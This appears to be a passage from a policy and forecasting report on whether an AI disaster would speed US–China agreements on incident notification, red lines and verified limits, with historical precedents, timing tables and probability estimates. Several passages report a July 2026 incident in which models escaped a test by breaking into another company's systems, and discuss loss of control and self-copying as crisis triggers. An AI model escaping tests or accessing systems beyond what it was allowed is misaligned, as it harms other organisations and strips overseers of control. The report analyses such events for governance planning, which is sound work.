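If 1 percent of the chips at a site are being used to cheat, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them 95 percent of the time, however large the site is. But the method works only at sites inspectors know about, so it can't find undeclared data centres or smuggled chips.

Capabilities are harder to check because a company can show inspectors a weaker version of its model. Some uses are even harder to check. For example, to confirm that no AI system controls a country's nuclear weapons, inspectors would need to see some of its most secret equipment.

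Coe and Vaynman's condition for arms control, that inspections must reveal cheating without revealing too much else, also applies to AI. The main secret in AI is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. A dishonest AI inspector could leave with the weights on a few storage drives, whereas inspectors at a missile factory could not take a missile. Leicht acknowledges real progress in making verification technically possible, but sees none in making it acceptable to governments that closely guard their models.

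Chips that report how people are using them do not yet exist at scale, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. A crisis might persuade governments to pay for such chips, but manufacturers would still need years to design them and get them into most data centres. In the first months after a disaster, negotiators would therefore have to choose between rules that can be checked with existing methods and rules that nobody can check.

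### The dispute over warning shots

Advocates of international rules on AI disagree about whether a disaster would help produce them. Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis, and they call preparing for one "explicitly second-best". Chesterman goes further, writing that major change in global institutions "requires crisis" and citing the League of Nations and the United Nations as examples. Ten of the 25 treaties counted had no trigger of any kind, so Chesterman's claim is wrong if it covers treaties as well as institutions. Those ten don't refute the weaker claim by Wilkinson and colleagues, because most of them required powerful states to give up little that they valued.

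Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to align in advance on a draft's main obligations, wording and implementation. A better objection to this advice is that governments that could follow it would already have settled much of what the same paper describes as close to impossible. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that states can discuss a text more freely when nobody has to sign it or pay for it yet, and that they can postpone disputes over enforcement and costs. But the pandemic negotiators also postponed the most expensive clause, and it is still missing.

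Leicht agrees that international rules will mostly be reactions to events, and concludes that designing whole institutions in advance is premature. Governments keep revising their view of how much AI matters, so a compromise that suited them when the issue was deepfakes or jobs may collapse once they see AI as a source of military power. Leicht's example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical law about consumer markets. When AI became politically prominent, ministers and heads of government took over from their advisers, reopened earlier compromises and nearly stopped the law from passing.

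But the AI Act did eventually pass, and early designs can succeed after political opposition first defeats them. The IAEA's two accident conventions failed in 1979 and succeeded in 1986, and the Soviet Union accepted a partial test ban eleven months after rejecting a very similar draft. These were short texts on narrow subjects, so they support writing drafts early and keeping them narrow. Leicht similarly recommends proposals that leaders could adopt at a "2am top-level crisis meeting" without accepting a whole package.

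People could also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy mistake and give people time to recover. Any clear disaster that humanity survives would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could blame the weakness. If terrorists tricked a model into helping them make a biological weapon, AI companies could answer that a smarter model would have recognized the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to COVID-19, which many experts thought a laboratory leak might have caused. Governments still did not agree on a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

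The best reply to the pessimistic prediction is that prepared politicians could use a minor AI disaster to restrict superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this. Some US officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the United States did so afterwards even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. A response to the wrong danger can also be useful later. If governments started counting advanced chips after a cyberattack, they could use the same records to enforce a limit on training. The incident of July 2026 only partly fits the pessimistic prediction, because it involved developers losing control of their own models, which is the problem Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

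Campaigners for a ban think the world has had enough warnings. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A month earlier, in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Miotti and Bilge (2026) wrote that OpenAI could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest risk rating in the company's safety policy. They cited a newspaper report that the company had then dismantled the team that assesses such dangers. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligent AI.

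One objection is that a ban is hard to define. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that AI already in use has the traits the American bill would prohibit, even by its sponsors' own account. A forecaster would object that even if Miotti is right about what governments should do, that is weak evidence about what they will do. Warnings can justify a ban without bringing one about, and by December the warnings of 2026 had produced only declarations and promises between governments.

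Some AI safety advocates offer politicians a more personal reason not to wait. Leaders survive most disasters and can pass a law afterward. But if the first AI disaster could kill everyone, including the leaders, they have as much reason to prevent it as to prevent an attack by a foreign power. These advocates compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had exploded one.

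The comparison with nuclear arms control partly works. The superpowers limited their nuclear arsenals without fighting a nuclear war first, which is good evidence that leaders can act on a danger they have only imagined. But the governments that first understood the bomb responded by trying to build it before their enemies did. When the superpowers first capped their missiles in 1972, each had more than a thousand that could reach the other. The 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy came after the bombing of two cities, and according to a case study collected by AI Safety Fundamentals, there may be no such vivid example before people try to govern future technologies. Politicians would also have to believe a claim about extinction that many experts dispute. Even a leader who believed it might decide it was safest to build the technology first.

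### Sputnik, and why a shock can speed up a race

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It harmed nobody, and it was part of the International Geophysical Year, which also helped produce the Antarctic Treaty. But the rocket that launched it was a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and many Americans concluded they were losing a race.

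Within a year of Sputnik, the American government had founded a military research agency, now called DARPA, and the space agency NASA, and Congress had approved about $1 billion for education, much of it for science and languages. In December 1957 NATO agreed to station American nuclear missiles in Europe. Some went to Turkey, where they became part of the bargaining in the Cuban missile crisis. The Outer Space Treaty came more than nine years after Sputnik and did not restrict missiles.

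Sputnik did help arms control in one accidental way. It passed over many countries without permission, and their governments did not object. This made it easier for the United States to launch spy satellites. Both sides later used such satellites to check compliance with the missile limits of 1972.

Sputnik showed Americans what a rival could do to them, while Chernobyl showed governments what a reactor could do to the country that built it and to its neighbours. A simple model shows why this matters. Let A be what a government expects to gain by getting ahead in AI, L what it would lose if a system escaped human control, and p the chance that racing ahead leads to such an escape. If the government trusts its rival to hold back, it does better by holding back as well when:

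p × L > (1 − p) × A

Suppose A is 10, L is 50 and p is 10 percent. The left side is 5 and the right side is 9, so the government races. A frightening accident that doubles p to 20 percent raises the left side to 10 and lowers the right to 8, so the government now prefers restraint. But if the same accident also convinces leaders that AI is twice as valuable as they thought, the right side rises to 16 and the government races again. These values are invented, but the July incident could have had both effects. The models escaped from a test, which is frightening, by breaking into another company's systems, which is a skill that armies want.

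The formula assumes that the government trusts its rival to hold back too. If the government expects its rival to race anyway, most of the danger will remain whatever it does, and holding back would only give up the lead. Better monitoring is therefore valuable in a crisis even if it doesn't change how frightened leaders are.

Whether an AI disaster leads to restraint also depends on the most obvious remedy for the harm. After a cyberattack by criminals using AI, the victims will want AI that finds and fixes flaws faster, so the attack could increase demand for powerful models. After a company loses control of its own model, a better model is a less convincing answer. Governments' sympathies matter too. Chesterman observes that many governments feared autonomous weapons but quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them because they supported Ukraine against Russia. An AI disaster is therefore more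 likely to lead to restraint if it comes from a developer's own system, harms both great powers, and leaves neither looking stronger, and more likely to lead to acceleration if it looks like an enemy's success.

### What governments can prepare

A prepared government can use a window of a few months that would otherwise close before talks began. Five kinds of preparation would help most, and each exists at least in part.

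| Preparation | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty texts | Drafts by researchers and campaigners, and the Council of Europe's AI convention | A draft limiting powerful models that governments have agreed to negotiate from |
| Agreed triggers | Danger thresholds in companies' own safety policies | An international threshold that obliges governments to act |
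| Incident channels | The US–China channel announced in September | Public rules on staffing and on what follows an alert |
| Verification tools | Satellite images, chip sales records and tests that companies allow | A proven way to check what a data centre is doing without exposing weights |
| Mandates with deadlines | A UN mandate to discuss AI | A mandate to negotiate binding limits by a fixed date |

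Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016 as their example of a draft that was ready in time. It added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft had been ready for years before the politics changed. No disaster caused the change, so the example shows that ready texts help when interests shift for any reason. But it also overstates how well the method works, because negotiators were amending a treaty that already had members, rules and a fund.

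Governments could come closer to those conditions by adding a protocol to the Council of Europe's convention, though the convention does not cover national defence and China has not signed it. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft of a much stricter treaty that would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation and require monitoring of large groups of chips. Leicht considers such complete designs premature, but negotiators could still borrow the draft's definitions or its rules on counting chips.

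Triggers have a precedent in banking. Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have scored the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. An AI trigger could work the same way. For example, governments might agree to meet within a week if a model copied itself onto outside computers and its developer could not shut it down within a day. Someone other than the developer would have to decide whether this had happened. OpenAI currently both sets its "critical" threshold and judges whether a model has reached it.

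The US–China incident channel is the newest of the five. Treasury Secretary Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, EconoTimes reports. Governments have a reason to withhold such warnings, because they would reveal a weakness and perhaps a new capability. Kelly and colleagues therefore argue for regular talks before the first crisis. Routine use makes an alert less dramatic and tests the equipment. Operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline have long exchanged test messages every hour. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News, which could give AI warnings a second route.

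Agreeing in advance to negotiate could save the most time. After the COVID-19 emergency declaration, governments took 22 months to agree to start negotiations. The UN General Assembly could pass a resolution that sets a trigger for opening treaty talks automatically and chooses the chair, place and deadline beforehand. States would find this easier to accept than a treaty because it would oblige them only to start talking. It would not settle disputes like those that kept the pandemic negotiators busy for another 41 months.

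Some preparation needs no new agreement between governments. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI, and that national AI institutes could form rapid-response teams with allies. They also ask companies to build shutdown mechanisms into their systems, because they think binding global rules on escalation through autonomous systems are decades away at best. These measures might limit the damage from an accident, but they would not bind the United States or China.

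### How preparation can fail

People will learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often. Suppose companies report 1,000 AI incidents a year, of which two are serious, and a trigger catches 90 percent of the serious ones but also responds to 5 percent of the rest. It would go off about 52 times a year, and about 50 of those alarms would be false. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would leave about three alarms a year, roughly two of them real. But a stricter trigger may miss the first sign of a new kind of danger. Governments could use two levels, with a simple response such as a phone call for the lower one and a meeting of ministers for the higher one.

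Campaigners have the same problem. If they describe every worrying test result as the last warning, officials may stop listening before a worse one arrives. But if they protect their credibility by waiting for a clear disaster, the disaster may never come, or may come too late, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

A draft can also fit the wrong crisis. A text about stolen model weights would be of little use if an AI-designed virus caused the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend modules that negotiators can combine to suit the event. A short common part could cover warning other countries, helping them and opening talks, with separate modules for cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Governments might then adopt the easier common part and postpone the module that requires them to give something up, as the pandemic negotiators did with their annex.

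Emergency powers are the most dangerous part of crisis planning to get wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have powers that start automatically under defined conditions, including the power to demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations. They would make these powers subject to courts and strict transparency rules. Without such limits, a government could use an AI emergency to favour one company, silence critics or take a powerful model for its own purposes. Leicht warns about agreements made in anger, using the Treaty of Versailles as an example. In 1919, leaders pushed aside expert advice because voters wanted to punish Germany, and the treaty contributed to the collapse of German democracy.

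An expiry date offers some protection against domestic emergency powers outlasting the emergency, although Congress made most of the Patriot Act's expiring provisions permanent within five years. Expiry dates suit treaties less well, because rivals may trust each other less when the time comes to renew, as the United States and Russia found with New START. Governments could therefore let emergency powers over companies lapse after a year unless legislators renew them, but set no end date for the international duties to warn and assist.

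## Estimating the odds and timing of AI agreements

How much a crisis can achieve by a given date depends on how long agreements take. The next table shows the timing of the pandemic, arms control and financial cases, in completed months from the trigger. "Earlier" means governments already had a mandate when the trigger came. Bank standards don't enter into force as treaties do, so for them the last column counts the months until banks had to start or finish complying.

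| Trigger and agreement | Mandate | Adoption | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS: Health Regulations of 2005 | Earlier | 26 | 51 |
| COVID-19: amended Health Regulations | 27 | 52 | 67 |
| COVID-19: Pandemic Agreement | 22 | 63 | Not yet, after 82 |
| Cuban missile crisis: hotline | None needed | 7 | 7 |
| Cuban missile crisis: Partial Test Ban Treaty | Earlier | 9 | 11 |
| China's first nuclear test: Non-Proliferation Treaty | Earlier | 44 | 64 |
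| Iran–Iraq war: Chemical Weapons Convention | Earlier | 52 | 104 |
| Herstatt: Basel Committee | None needed | 5 | 5 |
| Latin American debt crisis: Basel I | 15, by US law only | 71 | 124 |
| Lehman: Financial Stability Board | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Lehman: first version of Basel III | 2 | 27 | 51 |
| Lehman: completed Basel III | 2 | 110 | 195, in the EU |

Each field resembles a different kind of AI agreement.

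| Field | Median to mandate | Median to adoption (range) | Median to entry into force (range) | Closest AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 22 | 52 (26–63) | 67 (51 to over 82) | A worldwide treaty that trades safety duties for access to AI |
| Arms control | Before the trigger | 26.5 (7–52) | 37.5 (7–104) | A US–China hotline, red line or limit on models |
| Finance | 2 | 27 (5–110) | 51 (5–195) | Common tests for AI models, which national regulators would adopt |

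What governments had to give up explains the delay between crisis and agreement better than the agreement's field does. The hotline, the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board took five to seven months, and none of them required a country to change its behaviour. The other nine agreements took a median of 52 months to adoption and 67 months to entry into force. The test ban took only nine months, but the West had drafted it two months before the crisis.

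These medians cover only efforts that succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate how likely an agreement is, but they are a useful check on timing. If a crisis came in the middle of 2028 and governments worked at the median pace of the nine slower agreements, they would adopt a text in late 2032.

### Defining the outcomes

A forecast needs outcomes that people who disagree about AI could judge the same way. Each of the three outcomes below has two deadlines, the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. To count, an agreement's text must be public, or both governments must confirm that it contains the required terms.

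| Outcome | What must exist by the deadline | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | A written US–China arrangement that names the kinds of AI incident to report and the office on each side that receives reports | A promise to set up a channel, or a line with no agreed use |
| Red line | A treaty that forbids at least one use or behaviour of AI, with both countries having consented to be bound | A joint statement, or a signature that still needs ratification |
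| Verified limits | A treaty, binding on both countries, that caps or halts the development of the most capable models and lets outsiders check compliance | A duty to report, or a cap that each country checks for itself |

Incident notification has not happened yet, although the two governments announced a channel in September 2026. According to the White House text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the countries had established a dialogue but had only "agreed to establish" the channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the dialogue had been launched, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A dialogue can run for years without producing the terms this outcome requires.

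The nearest precedent for the red line is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes it as brief and non-binding, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that it was not a formal agreement. A treaty with the same content would count. Both countries already accept the principle, so they would give up little by signing one, but each would have to put the principle into a legal text.

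Verified limits are the hardest to define because advocates disagree about the threshold at which a limit should apply. Most proposals base it on the amount of computation used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The paper also proposes a treaty that would let a network of national AI safety institutes audit models above a threshold and pause development if the risks were unacceptable. That treaty would count as a verified limit here because the auditors could stop a company, but one that only required companies to pass on audit reports would not.

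The outcome doesn't require AI progress to stop. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that models would keep improving under a cap on computation as developers found better data and more efficient algorithms. Scholefield and colleagues report that most proposals therefore include periodic revisions to their thresholds.

### The formula

An agreement can come with a crisis or without one, so its probability is the sum of two paths:

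P = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Here *c* is the chance of a galvanizing crisis before the deadline, *a* is the chance of reaching the agreement by the deadline if such a crisis happens, and *b* is the chance of reaching it by then if no such crisis happens.

In an invented example with c = 0.4, a = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the crisis path contributes 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 and the calm path 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so P is 13 percent. If the agreement happens, the probability that a crisis came first is about 77 percent (0.10 / 0.13). For a forecaster, this is the most useful measure of how much the agreement depends on a crisis.

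The share of agreements on the crisis path can exaggerate the crisis's effect, because some of those agreements would have happened anyway, at the rate b. The crisis adds c × (a − b), which is 0.08 in the example, or 62 percent of the total. If a and b were equal, a crisis would add nothing, but with c at 0.9, 90 percent of agreements would still be on the crisis path.

### Choosing the inputs

The chance of a crisis depends on a definition that doesn't refer to how governments react. Here a galvanizing crisis is a new AI event, after 5 December 2026, that does at least one of the following:

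- kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage;
- shuts down hospitals, power or other essential services in two or more countries for at least a day;
- leaves a model running on outside computers for at least a day while its developer is unable to stop it.

The threshold for deaths and damage comes from a survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about the technology. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an AI event on that scale by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Assuming such an event happens, both groups gave a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2035. They also gave a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2031, apparently on the same assumption. Multiplying that 25 percent by each group's forecast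 for 2050 gives an overall chance of about 16 to 18 percent by 2031. If the 2031 forecast did not rest on that assumption, the overall chance is 25 percent.

LEAP's respondents answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The definition here is also wider than LEAP's, because it includes shutdowns and loss of control that kill nobody. A reasonable value for c by the end of 2030 is therefore 45 percent, with a range of 30 to 60. If the risk is the same every month, that implies about 15 percent by the end of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 20.

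The count of disasters gives a starting point for estimating a. Laplace's rule gave a 40 percent chance of a treaty within five years of a cross-border disaster, but a crisis before the end of 2030 would usually leave less than five years. The three treaties in the count came 5, 32 and 49 months after the disasters that preceded them. If a crisis is equally likely in each of the next 49 months, there would be time for a five-month treaty in about 90 percent of cases, for a 32-month treaty in about 35 percent, and for a 49-month treaty in almost none. The average is 42 percent, and 42 percent of 40 percent is about 17 percent.

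That 17 percent covers any AI treaty, including one that requires only a phone call. A red line needs both the United States and China to join in time, which seems a little more likely than not if a suitable text exists. This lowers the odds of a red line to about 10 percent. Verified limits also need outside inspection, for which the tools are incomplete, and would restrict something both countries value highly. Assuming a one-in-four chance that a treaty would meet all these conditions, the 17 percent falls to about 4 percent.

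*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) supports a low figure. It compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and rates AI as less favourable for cooperation on most of them. The ratings are qualitative, and they partly reflect the same rivalry and weak enforcement that already lower *a*, so subtracting again because of the ratings would count those problems twice.

The hotline, which took only seven months, is a better guide to incident notification than the treaties. Washington and Beijing have already promised a channel, and a new crisis would make its lack of rules embarrassing, so the estimated chance of an incident notification agreement by the end of 2030 is 75 percent.

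Calm years offer some evidence on b. For incident notification, officials need only finish what their leaders announced, though the channel's staffing was still unclear in November. An even chance or slightly better by the end of 2030 seems fair. For a red line, ten of the 25 treaties in the earlier count had no trigger, but nine of those ten were spread between 1959 and 2017, and they covered many different dangers. The chance of a red line on one danger in four years must be far smaller. An estimate of 3 percent allows for both governments having already endorsed human control in words. For verified limits, New START shows that rivals can agree on inspections without a disaster, but it followed decades of earlier nuclear treaties. AI has no earlier treaties to build on, so b is half a percent.

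The estimates below are this report's own judgements, not the results of a forecasting platform or survey. The ranges in brackets come from setting all the inputs to their low values, then all to their high values.

| Outcome and deadline | a | b | Estimate | Share through the crisis path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification, end of 2027 | 50% (40–60) | 35% (25–45) | 37% (27–48) | 20% |
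| Incident notification, end of 2030 | 75% (65–85) | 55% (40–70) | 64% (48–79) | 53% |
| Red line, end of 2027 | 2% (1–5) | 0.5% (0.2–1.5) | 0.7% (0.3–2) | 41% |
| Red line, end of 2030 | 10% (5–20) | 3% (1–6) | 6% (2–14) | 73% |
| Verified limits, end of 2027 | 0.5% (0.1–2) | 0.1% (0–0.3) | Under 1% | About half |
| Verified limits, end of 2030 | 4% (1–10) | 0.5% (0.2–2) | 2% (0.4–7) | 87% |

The 2027 values for the two treaties are so low because a crisis in the next thirteen months would leave, on average, only about six months to complete a treaty. Even the Chernobyl conventions took five months, and countries then had to join them.

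A new crisis accounts for 14 percent of the chance of an agreement on incident notification by the end of 2030, after subtracting what would have happened anyway. The figure is 51 percent for a red line and 76 percent for verified limits. Agreements that require more of the parties therefore depend more on a crisis, but verified limits, the most demanding of the three, remain unlikely even after one.

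### Changing the assumptions

A reader who disagrees with an input can replace it and recalculate. Three changes deserve a separate look, all for the end of 2030.

| Outcome | Central estimate | If a is half as large | If July 2026 was the crisis | If a crisis works mostly in its first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | 64% | 47% | 75% | 64% |
| Red line | 6% | 4% | 14% | 5% |
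| Verified limits | 2% | 1% | 5% | Under 1% |

Halving a does not halve the result, because b, the chance of agreement without a crisis, stays the same. For incident notification, the change would push a below b, so a crisis would make the arrangement less likely, which is possible. The U-2 incident of 1960 ruined a summit that might have produced a test ban, and an AI attack that one country blamed on the other could end the dialogue. But it's hard to see why most crises would have this effect on a simple warning channel.

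If the July 2026 incident already counts as the crisis, c becomes 1 and P equals a. The window also lengthens to 53 months, from OpenAI's disclosure to the end of 2030. All three historical lags would fit within it, so the starting rate returns to 40 percent, and a rises to 24 percent for a red line and 10 percent for verified limits.

But more than four months have passed without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and that is evidence too. Suppose that half of all successful responses have a mandate by this point and that unsuccessful ones never do. For the red line, Bayes's rule then gives:

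(0.24 × 0.5) / (0.24 × 0.5 + 0.76) = 0.14

The same step lowers the chance of verified limits from 10 to 5 percent. Even these figures are on the high side, because the 40 percent rate comes from disasters that did far more harm than the July incident. Under this assumption, the crisis path's share of every outcome is 100 percent, because the crisis has already happened. Anyone who quotes such a share should therefore say which events count as a crisis.

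The last column assumes that urgency fades before slow negotiations can finish. With a half-life of three months, only 6 percent of it is left after a year. A treaty that takes five months would still be possible, but those that take 32 or 49 months would not, which lowers the starting rate from 17 to 12 percent and the value of a for the red line from 10 to 7. The effect is modest because the 2030 deadline had already excluded most slow treaties. Verified limits lose nearly all their chance of following from a crisis, because no agreement in the table of lags that relied on inspectors came within a year. The odds of incident notification hardly change, because the hotline agreement took only seven months.

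### Published forecasts

Several platforms have questions about US–China agreements on AI, but small differences in wording change what is being predicted. Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions, gave a 9 percent chance in June 2026 that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Two older questions in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* concern a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, a prediction market where people bet play money, concerns an enforced halt. Another market, *AI singularity props*, covers an agreement to restrict research because of extinction risks.

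| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, June 2026 | The US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | Before 2029 | 9% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Both sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Before 2030 | 26% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Both are party to such a treaty | 2030 | 16% |
| Manifold, March 2026 | An enforced international moratorium on frontier AI | End of 2033 | 23% |
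| *AI singularity props*, May 2026 | The US, China and possibly others sign an agreement restricting frontier research | Before 2027 | 8% |

All five are higher than the 2 percent given above for verified limits by the end of 2030. Most of the difference from Metaculus probably comes from the wording. Its 9 percent forecast is for an agreement to limit development, and the question doesn't mention legal force or inspections. Under the treaty questions, a treaty that required monitoring but set no limits would count.

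The gap between 26 and 16 percent shows how much the odds depend on whether a country has to sign a treaty or be bound by it. Both numbers had been falling. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* put the chance of signature before 2030 at 35 percent in December 2024, and Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) put the chance of membership by 2030 at 19 percent in July 2025. Fewer than 30 people had answered either question by October 2025, compared with 144 for the 9 percent question, so a few new forecasters could have caused the decline.

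The moratorium market is harder to reconcile with the estimates here. At a constant monthly risk, 23 percent by the end of 2033 means about 15 percent by the end of 2030. To get 15 percent for verified limits from the formula, a would have to be about 33 percent, nearly twice the 17 percent calculated for a treaty of any kind. The market's figure is higher partly because a ban by a coalition without China would also count, if its members threatened to enforce it on others, and coordinated national policies could count too. But very few people have traded in this market, and they have little reason to tie up play money for seven years to correct a price that looks too high.

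The 8 percent market has a similar weakness. In May 2026 a signed agreement of that kind was already very unlikely within eight months, and with less than four weeks left there is still no mandate for one. An AI system also runs and settles this market, so traders have to guess how the system will interpret the wording.

Every forecast in the table predates the July incident. The 2 percent estimate takes into account that the incident was followed by much discussion but no negotiation of limits. A new Metaculus figure well above 9 percent would be a reason to raise that estimate.

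Expert surveys are even easier to misuse. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports on 362 responses collected for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, between April and June 2026. More than 70 percent of respondents believed that a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent, and only 9 percent expected it to have minimal consequences. Their shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, describes this result as more than 70 percent calling an accident "the most likely trigger for change". That is a different claim, because a person can think that an accident would help and still expect something else to trigger change first.

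Neither version gives a value for *a*, because the 70 percent is a share of respondents, not a probability, and governance can become more coherent without a treaty. More than 80 percent of the same respondents scored expected coherence by 2035 in the lower half of the scale. They saw a US–China deal as the most likely route to a binding agreement among many countries, which supports using those two countries to define the outcomes. However, 84 percent of those who gave a location were in North America, so the sample leans heavily towards the US side.

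The median expert in LEAP's survey also gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, many times the estimates for a binding US–China treaty. Two days after the survey closed, the American government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, but LEAP didn't count this because the company had already released them. After a crisis, governments will probably act at home long before they reach an agreement with each other.

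### Signs that should move the estimates

New evidence should change a forecast by an amount that depends on how surprising it would be if the agreement were not coming. The simplest method uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × k

Here k is how many times more often the sign appears when the agreement is coming than when it isn't. Suppose the two governments opened formal talks on a red line, and k for such talks is 8. The odds would rise from 0.064 (0.06/0.94) to 0.51, and the probability from 6 to 34 percent.

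| Sign | Outcome it affects most | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments name the offices that run the incident channel | Incident notification | Up sharply |
| They use the channel for a real incident, or test it on a schedule | Incident notification | Up |
| They open talks on a binding text with a deadline | Red line | Up sharply |
| The White House asks the Senate to approve a treaty on AI and nuclear weapons | Red line | Up sharply |
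| Both countries let outsiders test a verification method at a working data centre | Verified limits | Up sharply |
| Leading AI companies endorse one specific treaty text | Verified limits | Up |
| A new crisis passes six months without a mandate | Red line and verified limits | Down |
| Either country cancels the dialogue over trade or chips | All three | Down |

Staffing is a better sign of progress toward an agreement than another presidential speech. The Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that bureaucratic capacity may be a more immediate limit on the talks than strategic mistrust. An official in each government needs the authority to decide at short notice what to disclose about a domestic company's model. If neither side has given an official that authority by the summer of 2027, the estimate for the end of that year should fall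 well below 37 percent.

Years without a crisis are also evidence. If none comes by the end of 2028, the chance of one in the remaining two years is about 25 percent instead of 45, even if the monthly risk hasn't changed. There would also be half as much time left to reach an agreement without a crisis. A forecaster who repeats the old estimate at that point is unknowingly assuming higher odds for each remaining month.

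### Errors in judging the result

When a forecast's outcome is vague, everyone can claim to have been right. The forecast "The United States and China will cooperate on AI safety" arguably came true in September 2026, when they announced a dialogue, but in December one could still argue that it hadn't. Forecasters can prevent this by writing down before the deadline how they will judge the outcome, especially if the rule covers awkward cases, such as a secret text or a treaty that one country has signed but not ratified.

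Counting declarations as treaties raises the apparent success rate. If the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons counted as a red line, the forecast outcome would already have happened without an AI crisis, and a crisis would look unnecessary. A declaration can be a useful step toward a treaty, as the United Nations' 1963 resolution on weapons in orbit preceded the Outer Space Treaty. A declaration should therefore affect the forecast for a treaty, but not determine it.

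Adoption is also a poor measure of compliance, as the Soviet germ weapons programme showed. In Finke's scenario, where members can't switch off one another's data centres, the main reason to obey a limit on AI is that cheating would damage a country's reputation. A country could also leave lawfully. Finke recommends four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Most of the 86 international agreements he uses for comparison require longer notice. Verified limits that bound both countries on 31 December 2030 would count as a success in this forecast, even though either country could give four months' notice that day and be free of its obligations by the following May.
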